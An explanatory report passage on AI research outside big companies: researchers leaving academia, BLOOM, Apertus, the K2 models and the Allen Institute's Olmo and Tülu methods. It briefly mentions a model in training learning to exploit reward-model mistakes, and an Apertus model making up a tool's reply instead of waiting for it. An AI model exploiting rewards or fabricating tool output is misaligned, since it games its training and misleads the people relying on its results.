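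Researchers can also work for a company while keeping their university post. In Gofman and Jin's count, 70 of the 211 professors held such dual appointments. Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job in 2017–2021, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016, while the rate for scientists in general didn't change. The share of the AI researchers' income that came from second jobs rose from 6.3% to 7.6% between the same periods, while the share for scientists in general stayed at about 5%. These figures leave out most consulting, which American employers report on a different tax form, and they include second jobs of every kind.

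A dual appointment keeps a professor in contact with students and may give the students access to company chips. It also divides the professor's time and can lead to disputes over what to publish. Gofman and Jin counted full and partial departures together, so their main results do not measure how much less a dual appointment harms students than a full departure does.

### Where new PhDs go

A widely repeated figure is that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), for example, takes it from Ahmed and colleagues. It was accurate for 2020, but the share has changed since. The education chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index* gives the yearly numbers for the United States and Canada, from a survey of computing departments:

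| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 64 | 63 | 7 | 48% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Graduates have shifted towards academic jobs since 2022. Academia took 66 of the 80 additional graduates, and industry and government took the rest. The number going to industry stayed almost flat, while the share fell by 12 percentage points. The chapter's summary incorrectly says that industry's share "has stayed flat" and that academia took all the growth.

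Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a brain drain. But companies hired nearly the same number of new PhDs in 2022, 2023 and 2024, while universities produced more of them each year. Some graduates may have entered academia because companies weren't hiring more people, and the survey doesn't separate them from those who preferred academia. It also doesn't separate professorships from temporary research posts. The 2024 total was only 442 people, so the choices of a few dozen graduates can visibly change the results.

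New PhDs and established researchers may also be moving in opposite directions. Ruff (2026), in *From Campus to Community Part Two*, accepts that academia may be regaining some appeal to early-career researchers but argues that industry still draws its most senior ones. Ruff chairs the board of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and offers no new data on senior departures. The detailed counts end in 2018 for professors and in 2021 for the Census records, before ChatGPT set off the current competition for staff.

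The turn may already have ended. In June 2025, Sternlicht reported in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* that technology companies were offering new graduates high six-figure and even seven-figure salaries. Academic jobs became less secure at about the same time. American science agencies cut grants and laid off staff, and AAU, the association of leading North American research universities, says young scientists are growing more pessimistic about their funding.

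### Compute, pay or colleagues

Researchers who move to a large company usually get more chips, more money and a bigger group of able colleagues at once, so it is very hard to tell which of these motivated the move. Jurowetzki and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the motives without salary data. Akcigit and colleagues have salary data but no record of how much compute each person could use before and after moving.

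Top industry pay began to rise steeply in the early 2010s. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which improves reliably with more data and compute. After that year, the yearly rate at which academics under 40 moved to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for smaller and younger firms stayed at 2.6%. This later shift towards the firms that owned the chips is what one would expect if access to them had become more important. But those firms could also afford the highest salaries, so pay alone could have caused it.

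Other researchers seem to have moved to follow colleagues. Geoffrey Hinton joined Google in 2013 with two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. In 2015, Uber hired about 40 researchers from Carnegie Mellon's robotics programme. Microsoft's hires from the Allen Institute for AI suggest that nonprofit institutes can lose groups too. Once a few leading researchers have left, a university has less to offer those who remain, even if its pay and equipment are unchanged.

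The fall in publications raises a similar problem. Akcigit and colleagues remove some of the bias by comparing two groups who both chose to change jobs and whose output followed similar trends before the move. But researchers who have lost interest in writing papers, or have an idea worth patenting, are more likely to choose a company. Some of the 64% fall may therefore come from a change of plan that led to the move, rather than from the move itself.

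Miserocchi and colleagues use a leading conference's decisions to accept or reject papers to compare similar authors, which brings their study closer to an experiment. After a publication, men were more likely than women to move to top firms, while female students and postdocs became more likely to get tenure-track posts. This is good evidence that employers respond to a publication, but it doesn't explain why a researcher with several offers picks one of them.

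A survey of AI researchers could help show why they leave universities if it compared job offers, as Stern did, and also recorded how many GPUs came with each offer and whether former colleagues worked there. Another approach would be to check whether fewer people leave a university after it gets a large cluster. The answer would matter for public spending, because a supercomputer can keep researchers who would otherwise leave for compute but does little to keep those who would leave for pay.

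## Public supercomputers and a state-funded university: BLOOM, Apertus and K2

Public supercomputers let academics train models far too large for a university cluster, though they may not keep professors who want company salaries. Researchers trained BLOOM, released in 2022, on a French public supercomputer and Apertus on a Swiss one. The K2 models come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which Abu Dhabi's government founded in 2019 and funds. If lack of money holds academic developers back, a university funded by a rich state should do noticeably better than a team that shares a supercomputer with the rest of a country's scientists.

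### BLOOM and the BigScience workshop

BLOOM came out of BigScience, a research workshop that ran for about a year from spring 2021. OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in 2020 and let outsiders use it only through a paid service. BigScience set out to build a model of that size in the open. Hundreds of researchers took part, most of them volunteers with jobs elsewhere, in working groups on data, model design, evaluation and law. Hugging Face, a startup that runs the main website for sharing open models, started and coordinated the project, and its engineers did much of the work on the training run. BLOOM is therefore a less clear case of academic leadership than Apertus.

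According to *BLOOM* (2022), the collaboration's own paper, training took three and a half months on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government. It used 384 A100 chips for about 1.08 million GPU-hours, under a computing grant that BigScience valued at €3 million. BigScience did not have to raise that sum in cash, and the volunteers' employers kept paying their salaries.

BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The BigScience team called its performance competitive and found that it improved with further training on a wide mix of tasks. In English, BLOOM performed about as well as the original GPT-3, which was two years old by then, and worse than newer company models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT.

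Part of the reason was how the team divided its compute between parameters and text. BLOOM learned from about 366 billion tokens, or two per parameter. In March 2022, the month its training began, researchers at DeepMind showed that a model gets the most out of a fixed amount of compute at around 20 tokens per parameter. By the rule of thumb used earlier, BLOOM took:

6 × (176 × 10⁹) × (366 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ calculations

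The compute used for BLOOM could have trained a model of 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, which would probably have been better and certainly cheaper to run. But the team would have needed three times as much text, and it had already spent a year collecting what it had. OpenAI had also trained GPT-3 on few tokens for its size, fewer than two per parameter. A company could apply the lesson to its next model, but BigScience did not train a successor to BLOOM.

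Anyone could download BLOOM's weights, but the licence banned particular uses, such as giving medical advice or predicting for the police who will commit a crime. Ordinary open-source licences contain no such bans, so some users would not count BLOOM as open source.

The workshop had a planned end. Its volunteers had other jobs to return to, the grant covered one large training run, and no institution employed a team to maintain the model or train a successor. In their conclusion, the BigScience researchers hoped that a record of the experience would help others organise similar collaborations. The work on data continued after the workshop ended. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow later started BigCode, a similar collaboration for models that write programs. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus on BigCode's collection of program code and on FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two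 huge collections of web pages from Hugging Face.

### Who paid for Apertus, and who built it

Switzerland has a more permanent arrangement, the Swiss AI Initiative, a standing programme led by EPFL and ETH Zurich. The national supercomputing centre, CSCS, gives it time on the Alps supercomputer. EPFL's launch announcement puts the investment in Apertus and related models for particular fields at over 10 million GPU-hours. Funding also came from the ETH Board, which oversees both universities, and from partners including Swisscom, the country's largest telecommunications company. At the November 2026 H100 rental price of $3.26 an hour, 10 million hours would cost about $33 million. This estimate is rough because Alps uses a close relative of the H100 and the Swiss public had already bought the machine.

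Alps has 10,752 of these chips, and the first Apertus run used up to 4,096 of them, or 38%. No project had put such a load on Alps before, so the engineers spent the early weeks finding faults that smaller jobs had not exposed. A bug in the chips' driver slowed the run unpredictably, another in the operating system crashed whole machines, and the disks could not deliver data fast enough. Later, the team tried 8-bit arithmetic. Training sped up by 26%, but after about 300 billion tokens the error rose sharply, so the team went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and to 16-bit arithmetic.

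Universities are good at testing new training methods on a small scale, and this helped the team. They combined several recent methods, some from their own laboratories, in a 3-billion-parameter test model, which needed 30–40% fewer tokens than a standard design to reach the same training error. But they had less chance to test settings at full scale. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the 70-billion-parameter model's learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the parameters, too low. They say the tight schedule left them no time to try other values.

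The staff also changed quickly. The first technical report lists a core team of 17 people under three leads. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on the next version, lists the same three leads and a core team of 23, but only six of the original 17 are in it. Two more are listed as contributors, and the other nine do not appear. Some of the nine may have finished a degree or returned to their own research. A university has to expect such turnover, whereas a company that lost contact with half of its core engineers in a year would worry about losing their knowledge.

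### Honouring opt-outs after the fact

The owner of a website can post a file called robots.txt that tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. Developers who respect these files usually follow the version in force on the day of the crawl. Many owners blocked AI crawlers only once chatbots had become popular, so their older pages are still in the collections that developers use. The Apertus team removed them in four steps:

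1. They ranked web domains by how much text each had contributed to FineWeb and FineWeb-2.
2. They took the top million English domains and the top million in other languages.
3. They fetched each site's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025 and looked for rules against AI crawlers.
4. They deleted whatever those rules now blocked from every crawl since 2013.

This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest, a small loss for a model meant to be usable under European law. The method has gaps, however. The team kept a site's text if it could not find a robots.txt file, and it did not check domains outside the top two million. A robots.txt file also reflects the wishes of the site's owner, who may not be the author, and does not affect copies of the same text elsewhere.

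Two other filters targeted personal data and toxic text. Pattern-matching software replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. The team did not use it on code and mathematics, where it produced too many false positives. For toxic text, the team trained classifiers in nine of the 1,811 languages in the training data and deleted the 5% of documents that scored worst in each of the nine.

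### Stopping a model from reciting its training text

A model that sees a passage many times may learn to reproduce it word for word, which can infringe copyright or reveal private information. To limit this, Hernández-Cano and colleagues changed what the model learns from. In ordinary pre-training, every token counts towards the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They used a variant called Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out:

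loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

P is the probability the model gave the correct token, xᵢ. Gᵢ is 0 for a token that the program leaves out and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens with Gᵢ = 1. The model still uses the omitted tokens as context for later ones, but it is not trained to predict them.

The program omits 2% of tokens, or about ten in a stretch of 500. It decides whether to omit each token by running the preceding 50 tokens through a formula that always gives the same output for the same input, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps. If the choice were random, the model would learn the missing words the next time the passage appeared. To reproduce the passage, the model has to guess at each gap, and a wrong guess tends to make the rest of the text diverge from the original.

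To test this, the team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the training data between one and 128 times each. They then gave the model the start of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens it produced with the original. They scored the output from 0 to 1 by how much of the original it reproduced in the right order. Passages that the model had seen 128 times scored about 0.18 on average, hardly more than passages it had never seen.

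Only 22 of the 10,672 planted passages scored 0.7 or higher, and all came from famous works such as the Bible, the US Constitution, Shakespeare's plays and Keats's poems. These texts also appeared on many websites in slightly different layouts. One extra line break changes the 50 tokens that go into the formula, so the gaps fall in different places and the model can learn from one copy what it missed in another. The method therefore works worst on texts that many sites have copied. It would probably have the same weakness with popular song lyrics and widely reprinted news stories, whose owners are among the people most likely to complain.

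### What version 1.5 added

The team built Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, by training the two existing models further, the 8-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger one on 2 trillion. The new models accept images and sound as well as text, but answer only in text. Separate software divides a picture into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and replaces each block with one of 131,072 codes, so a picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. Each second of sound becomes 40 tokens. The model processes these codes the same way it processes words, which let the team keep nearly all of its existing training software.

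Apertus 1.5 can also take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before, and has an optional mode in which it reasons before answering. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this mode raised the smaller model's score from 51% to 71%. Extra training on Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, improved its translations. In a blind comparison, bilingual raters gave the smaller model's translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, 77 out of 100, up from 52 for version 1.0. A European model almost three times its size scored 3.5. The raters came from the team and its professional contacts.

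The larger model gave made-up answers to short factual questions more often than its predecessor did, 60% of the time compared with 54%. Both models sometimes name another developer as their maker, perhaps because the training data includes text from other chatbots. They also cannot reason and use outside tools in the same answer. Companies now sell models mainly as agents that do both for hours, but Xu and colleagues say they did not design this release for such work.

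Even an update is expensive, apparently because the main training run uses only a small share of the compute, as at OpenAI. Xu and colleagues logged about 2 million GPU-hours for the additional pre-training, a third of what the original run took, but CSCS allocated 9 million hours over the whole project, worth about $29 million at the rental price above. The other 7 million went on post-training, experiments, tests and phases missing from the logs.

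Sharing a machine caused problems that a company with its own cluster would not have. For about two weeks in the middle of the project, another group needed all of Alps, and Apertus trained only on nights and weekends. The longest stage of the larger model's training ran in 65 separate pieces. Restarts, stalls and time spent saving the model reduced its average training speed to about 30% below its speed while running.

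Collecting images also caused trouble for other scientists. Many image collections are lists of web addresses, so the team's software had to visit a huge number of sites. A few were on security blacklists, so internet providers blocked an address that everyone on Alps shared. The team stopped downloading until it had built a filter with the centre's security staff. In its first full use, the filter rejected fewer than one download in 10,000.

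The larger model's training run stopped before it had seen all the images and sound that the team had prepared, and it does worse than the smaller model on several image and sound tests. Xu and colleagues attribute these 2026 results to both the early stop and the low learning rate carried over from version 1.0, a setting that the team had no time to check in 2025.

### Who uses Apertus

Besides providing funding, Swisscom offers Apertus to business customers on servers in Switzerland, and it gave participants in a national series of hackathons an easy way to try the model. Outside Switzerland, the main host is Public AI, a group that promotes AI as a public service. CSCS runs its own service for Swiss academics.

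CSCS (2026) describes several uses of Apertus. The canton of Ticino translates confidential government documents with it, so it does not have to send them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs the model on its own equipment to prepare local political news, and has built a tool that searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. EPFL researchers used Apertus as one of the starting points for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building medical models.

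These users want to keep their data in their own country or to know what went into the model, and a stronger model on an American company's servers would not meet either need. The examples come from the project's own publicity and include no user numbers, so they show that Apertus is useful to some people, but not how widely it is used.

Outside users have also improved the model. About 50 engineers and other experts from 15 organisations tried version 1.5 a month before its release. One company, OnPrem.ai, found that the larger model would sometimes request information from another program and then make up the reply instead of waiting for it. The company traced the problem to a faulty setting and confirmed that the version prepared for release had the corrected one.

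Apertus's funders, unlike BLOOM's, have planned for its future. CSCS promises regular updates over the coming years, and the team has already released 16 smaller models for cheaper hardware. In *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), Public AI expects Apertus 2 in "months, not years". The project's ambition is limited, however. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of its three leads, told CSCS that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

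Apertus also differs from BLOOM in its licence. It uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use and bans no particular application. However, people who download version 1.5 must accept a separate acceptable-use policy. The team also publishes a charter of the principles it wants the model to follow, so someone who disagrees with one can see what to change and retrain the model.

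### K2 and Abu Dhabi's university

MBZUAI is closer to a company laboratory in its resources and ambitions. Its president, Eric Xing, was a professor at Carnegie Mellon. The university's Institute of Foundation Models has laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi, so it can hire from the same pool as the large companies. It works with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Cerebras, an American chip maker. Its K2 models are unrelated to Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

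The university's main fully open model is K2-V2, which has 70 billion parameters, the same as the larger Apertus. *K2-V2* (2025) uses the term "360-open" for a release that includes the weights, the complete training data and a full history of the training. Unlike the first Apertus team, the institute included reasoning problems, long documents and tool use throughout training, so that a short final stage could turn the model into a strong reasoner.

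The institute calls K2-V2 the strongest fully open model and says that it beats Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Tests by Xu and colleagues had more mixed results. Before post-training, K2-V2 scored lower on factual knowledge than the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 32B, a model less than half its size. After post-training and with reasoning switched off, it beat the updated Olmo 3.1 32B by eight points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. But it scored only 31% on following exact instructions, against 87% for Olmo. A score that low from an otherwise capable model may mean that the testers ran it in a way its developers had not intended.

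### The dispute over K2 Think

K2 Think, released in September 2025, was more controversial. The university built it from one of Alibaba's pre-trained Qwen2.5 models, so, as with Stanford's Alpaca, only the later stages of training were academic. Cheng, Fan and Hao (2025), in *K2-Think*, claimed that the model, with only 32 billion parameters, matched or beat much larger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek's V3.1, and that it did best in mathematics. It ran on Cerebras chips at 2,000 tokens a second, many times faster than most chatbots.

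In the K2 Think system, a separate model drafted a plan for the problem. The K2 Think model then wrote three answers, and another step picked the best one.

Within days, researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab published a rebuttal with three main complaints. Some of the mathematics and programming problems in the tests were also in the training data. K2 Think had three attempts and outside help, while its rivals had only one attempt. Some of those rivals were also tested at weaker settings, or in older versions, than they should have been.

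Overlap between training and test data is a more serious complaint than the use of extra attempts. Extra attempts are a legitimate way to get better answers, and Cheng and colleagues said openly that they were presenting a system that used such methods. The scores still can't support a claim about the efficiency of a 32-billion-parameter model, because a rival might gain just as much from the same methods. When training and test data overlap, nobody can tell from the published score how much of it came from memorization, even if the overlap is disclosed.

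The ETH researchers could find the overlap because the training data was public. A company that keeps its data secret might have the same problem in its scores, but outsiders would find it very hard to prove. Openness therefore made K2 Think look worse than a secretive rival with the same faults would, which gives developers a reason not to release their data.

The evidence for the later K2 Think V2, which has 70 billion parameters, is stronger because Xu and colleagues tested it themselves. Several of them work at ETH Zurich and had no reason to flatter a competitor. The model solved 75% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, and correctly answered 60% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Independent testing answers the complaint about unequal conditions, but it doesn't rule out overlap with the training data, because both sets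 of questions were public before the model came out.

### Was money the limit?

Apertus 1.5 and the K2 models are a fairly good comparison for this question because they have versions of the same size and the same team tested both. Their scores before post-training are close and don't show that Abu Dhabi's funding produced a much better pre-training run. K2-V2 averages 48.4% on six tests of factual knowledge, and Apertus averages 47.3%. Apertus is slightly ahead on a set of school mathematics problems and three points ahead on multilingual tests.

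The large gap appears in the finished models. With its reasoning mode on, the larger Apertus scores 22% on the 2025 AIME and 30% on GPQA, compared with 75% and 60% for K2 Think V2. Post-training normally needs far less compute than pre-training, so a shortage of chips is a less likely explanation than MBZUAI having better reasoning data, more people who knew how to use it, or a stronger interest in mathematics. The tests before post-training may also have missed some reasoning ability that MBZUAI had already built into its model.

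In the same tests, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 7B scored 69% on the AIME with a tenth of the parameters of the larger Apertus model. This result makes a shortage of money look even less convincing as a full explanation.

Money may still matter, even if it doesn't buy a larger final run, because it lets a developer discard a flawed model and train a new one. BigScience learned too late that it had chosen the wrong balance of parameters and training text, and it had no grant for another run. The Apertus team suspected that it had chosen a bad learning rate but built on the same model anyway, because starting again would have taken another 6 million GPU-hours.

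Neither university has caught up with companies. Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with well under half the parameters of either university's model, averaged 68% on the same six knowledge tests, about 20 points more than both. Alibaba doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of that lead comes from more compute, better text, or text the Apertus team would have refused to use.

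## The Allen Institute for AI and its Olmo models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, developed Olmo 3 7B, the model that beat the much larger Apertus at competition mathematics. In August 2025, Ai2 won a share of $152 million in public and company money to build open models for science. By May 2026, the core of its Olmo team had left for Microsoft.

### Between a university and a company

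Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in 2014. Ai2 doesn't award degrees and, as a charity under American tax law, has no shareholders. It had about 200 staff in March 2026, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site.

Ai2 shares several of its leaders with the University of Washington. Ali Farhadi, a professor there since 2012, joined Ai2 in 2015 to run its computer vision research and became chief executive in 2023. Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo, and Ranjay Krishna, who led the Molmo models for images and text, also held posts at the university. In 2024, Ai2's board of directors included the university's president, one of its computer science professors, and an executive from Microsoft Research.

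Olmo therefore comes close to being academic-led, but the professors directed it as Ai2 staff and answered to Ai2's board. This arrangement gave them professional engineers and a team that could stay together from one model to the next. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert, a former Ai2 researcher, describes the institute as a rare niche between academia and industry.

### From Olmo 1 to Olmo 3.1

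Ai2 released the first Olmo in early 2024 and Olmo 2 later that year. It released *Olmo 3* on 20 November 2025 and an update, Olmo 3.1, three weeks later.

Alongside Olmo, Ai2 developed a series of post-training methods called Tülu, which it first applied to other developers' models. Nathan Lambert joined from Hugging Face in October 2023 and helped with Tülu 2. In 2024 Lambert gathered colleagues for a more ambitious project, Tülu 3, in which they tried to post-train Meta's pre-trained Llama 3 models better than Meta had. Lambert sent 40% more messages than anyone else at Ai2 while coordinating Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, and received an in-house award for it called "The Cat Herder".

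### How Tülu 3 works

Tülu 3 trains a model in three stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to many kinds of request.
2. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the training program takes a better and a worse answer to the same request and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.
3. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model practises on problems whose answers a program can check.

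The Tülu 3 team coined the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Until then, developers had mostly used reinforcement learning with a second model that predicted which answers people would like. That second model makes mistakes, and the model in training can learn to exploit them. RLVR replaces the second model with a simple check. For example, the model in training writes out a full answer to a mathematics problem, and a checker compares the final number with the known solution, awarding 1 if they match and 0 if not. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded answers more likely and repeats the process with new problems.

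The aim is to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

r(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here r is the reward for answer y to problem x, π is the probability that the current model gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability that the model would have given it at the start of the stage. The second term penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model might get better at arithmetic while losing its ability to hold a conversation.

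In one common version, the model tries each problem several times, and the program compares each attempt's reward with the average. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct answers score +0.75 and become more likely, while the wrong ones score −0.25 and become less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. The problems must therefore be ones the model fails sometimes but not always.

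RLVR suits mathematics, programming and instructions with a clear test, such as a word limit. It's much less useful for essays or advice. A checker that looks only at the final answer also gives full reward to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

Ai2 had this method before most people had heard of reasoning models, but the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to greater effect first. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model trained with similar rewards. Lambert admits in Interconnects that Ai2 was too slow to react, given its similar work. The team had hoped to release Olmo 3 in June or July 2025. It released the model months later than planned but got the chance to train a bigger one.

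### What Ai2 releases, and what it costs to make

Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes how Ai2 trained Olmo 3. Ai2 began with pre-training, followed by "midtraining", a shorter stage on more carefully chosen text, and then training on long documents. It made three kinds of finished model from the resulting base model. Olmo 3 Instruct, the ordinary assistant, and Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length, both went through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 RL Zero from the base model using only reinforcement learning.

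Outsiders can download the materials for each stage, including the data and saved copies of the model. RL Zero is especially useful to researchers because it lets them see the effect of reinforcement learning alone, which is hard to isolate in a model that has already been trained to imitate thousands of worked solutions. They can also search the pre-training data to check whether the test problems appeared there.

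In October, Ai2 (2026) reported that Google had recreated the Olmo 3 7B training run on its own chips. Few of the many developers who say others could retrain their models can point to anyone who has. Google's run is strong evidence that the published instructions are complete, although few organizations are as rich as Google.

The training itself is cheap by company standards. Olmo 3 32B, the largest model in the family, learned from about 6 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, its pre-training took:

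6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ calculations

That is about 800,000 GPU-hours at the chip speed used in the earlier estimate, or $2.6 million at the November 2026 rental price. Apertus took more than seven times as many GPU-hours.

Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes on exploratory work rather than the final model. If that held for Olmo 3 32B, the whole effort would have cost about $15 million. The final run's share would be 18%, compared with roughly 10% at OpenAI in 2024. Ai2 uses the figure to argue for openness, because other laboratories can learn from published experiments without paying for them again. That is a good argument, but the saving depends on how many of those laboratories would otherwise have run the same experiments.

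### Allen's estate, the NSF and Nvidia

Allen's company, Vulcan, originally funded Ai2, and his estate took over after his death in 2018. Before Farhadi became chief executive, Ai2 and the estate were drawing up a ten-year plan that assumed the estate's contribution and outside fundraising would both grow, according to GeekWire. Neither Ai2 nor the estate announced the outcome.

Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created in 2022 on Allen's instructions. The Spokesman-Review reported at the fund's public launch in August 2025 that Allen's sister Jody chairs it. She also sits on Ai2's board. The fund planned to give away at least $500 million over four years for bioscience, the environment and uses of AI that benefit people and the planet.

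People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire in March 2026 that the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual budget with a system in which Ai2 would have to submit proposals. They expected the fund to favor practical uses of AI over building open general-purpose models. The fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that its own strategies were still under development.

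A proposal has to describe the work in advance, unlike an annual budget. That suits a project to monitor forests better than one to find out how to train the next Olmo. The fund's later grants fit the reported preference. In September 2026 it backed a five-year project of nearly $95 million to design biological molecules with AI, according to Axios' *Seattle science powerhouses bet big on AI-designed biology* (2026). Nearly half goes to the Allen Institute, a separate bioscience organisation that Allen founded in 2003.

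The $152 million award is meant for the sort of work the fund seemed to be moving away from. Over five years, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) is giving $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI) project. NSF's share comes from a programme for infrastructure too big for an ordinary grant but too small to be a national facility. Ai2 leads the project, and four universities, including the University of Washington, also receive support. Nvidia has a commercial reason to contribute, since researchers who build on these models will need chips.

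The award averages about $30 million a year. If Ai2 spent all of it on renting H100s, it would get 9.3 million GPU-hours a year, about as many as the Swiss supercomputing centre allocated to Apertus 1.5. The real figure will differ because the award also pays for people and part of it comes as equipment.

Ai2 announced on 7 May 2026 that the project's computing cluster was running. GeekWire reported that the cluster uses Nvidia's B300 chips and is in a data centre outside Austin that Cirrascale, a cloud company, manages for Ai2. Ai2 didn't give the number of chips and said it was aiming for efficient, shared use rather than size.

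### The departures of 2026

Ai2 announced Farhadi's resignation on 12 March, along with the departure of Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer. Later that month, GeekWire reported that both were going to Microsoft with Hajishirzi and Krishna. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their posts at the University of Washington. They joined a group led by Mustafa Suleyman that builds advanced models, partly so that Microsoft will depend less on OpenAI.

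In May, GeekWire named six more researchers who had moved to Microsoft: Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. That made at least ten people, or about 5% of Ai2's staff. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures", but the ten included the core of the Olmo team, whose knowledge of how to train a large model was hard to replace.

Lynda Stuart, the fund's first chief executive, left on 8 May, nine months after the public launch. GeekWire reported no reason. Lambert left Ai2 later in 2026, but not to join Microsoft.

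### The reasons they gave

Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, attributed Farhadi's departure to the cost of computing. Farhadi wanted to work at the frontier, and Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to ask whether trying to keep up was the best use of donors' money. At the rate that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together expected to spend on AI in 2026, the fund's $3.1 billion would last less than two days.

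The people who spoke to GeekWire about the fund gave another reason, that researchers who build general-purpose models faced less certain support. This doesn't contradict Hilf, but it places some of the responsibility on the donor rather than the market. Hilf may not be neutral on that point, because in 2024 he was also chief executive of Vale Group, the renamed Vulcan. But GeekWire's sources were anonymous, and they and Hilf agreed that Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded, so any shortfall was still to come.

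Lambert's reasons were more personal. After Olmo 3 it was clear that "some changes were coming", and Lambert never got another big post-training project started. According to the post, Ai2 still has "plenty of resources" for research that matters, but Lambert needed a new start. Lambert came close to taking an industry job but chose to keep working on open models, and has since proposed a consortium to fund them. Lambert complains that scientists can't easily get support for ambitious work in the public interest, and that many who once wanted to be professors now feel pressure to chase money, but doesn't blame colleagues who went to companies.

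Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2 who became interim chief executive, replied that the remaining team had the experience to carry on. In a May Q&A with Ai2, Clark said open models remained fundamental because they let other scientists study how such systems work. Clark also drew the opposite conclusion from Hilf's point, arguing that a nonprofit can spend years on questions that won't produce quick results. Clark thinks rapid AI progress has made such questions easier to neglect. But the priorities Clark listed included scientific discovery, robotics and the environment as well as the science of AI systems, so the reply is also consistent with a shift towards applications.

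### Ai2 after the departures

Clark was still interim chief executive in May 2026, while the board looked for a permanent one, and Ai2 appears not to have announced a successor by early December. Noah Smith, a University of Washington professor and a senior research director at Ai2, leads the OMAI project. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, has returned as a research lead.

The new releases show no sign of a collapse. One of them, Olmo Hybrid, combines attention, which ordinary transformers use to look up specific details from earlier in a passage, with recurrent layers, which keep a compact running summary. The hybrid matched Olmo 3 7B on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, after training on 49% fewer tokens. In October, Ai2 was pre-training the next Olmo with this design and a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only part of the model to reduce computation.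 Ai2 also published the training software, Olmo-core 3.

Ai2 made four more releases in the week of 30 November. The first was Olmicro, a set of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. All five share a design and training recipe, so researchers can study how abilities change with size and during training.

Ai2 next released DR Tulu 2, an agent that searches for sources and writes up what it finds. A training run for this kind of agent can make 10 million searches, and commercial search fees for the first version came to about $5,000 a run. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes how the team avoided these fees by collecting web pages beforehand and letting the agent search them on local machines. In one comparison, this cut the search cost from $4,548 to $17.52 and the average wait for results from 186 seconds to 0.8. Microsoft can easily afford $5,000 a run, but that cost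 is enough to stop a doctoral student from running an experiment five times. According to HeadTopics' *わずか40億パラメーターで100倍規模の大型AIモデルに匹敵する調査能力を備えた「DR Tulu 2」が登場* (2026), the agent starts from Qwen3.5-4B, a model from Alibaba. Outsiders can therefore repeat Ai2's part of the training but not Alibaba's.

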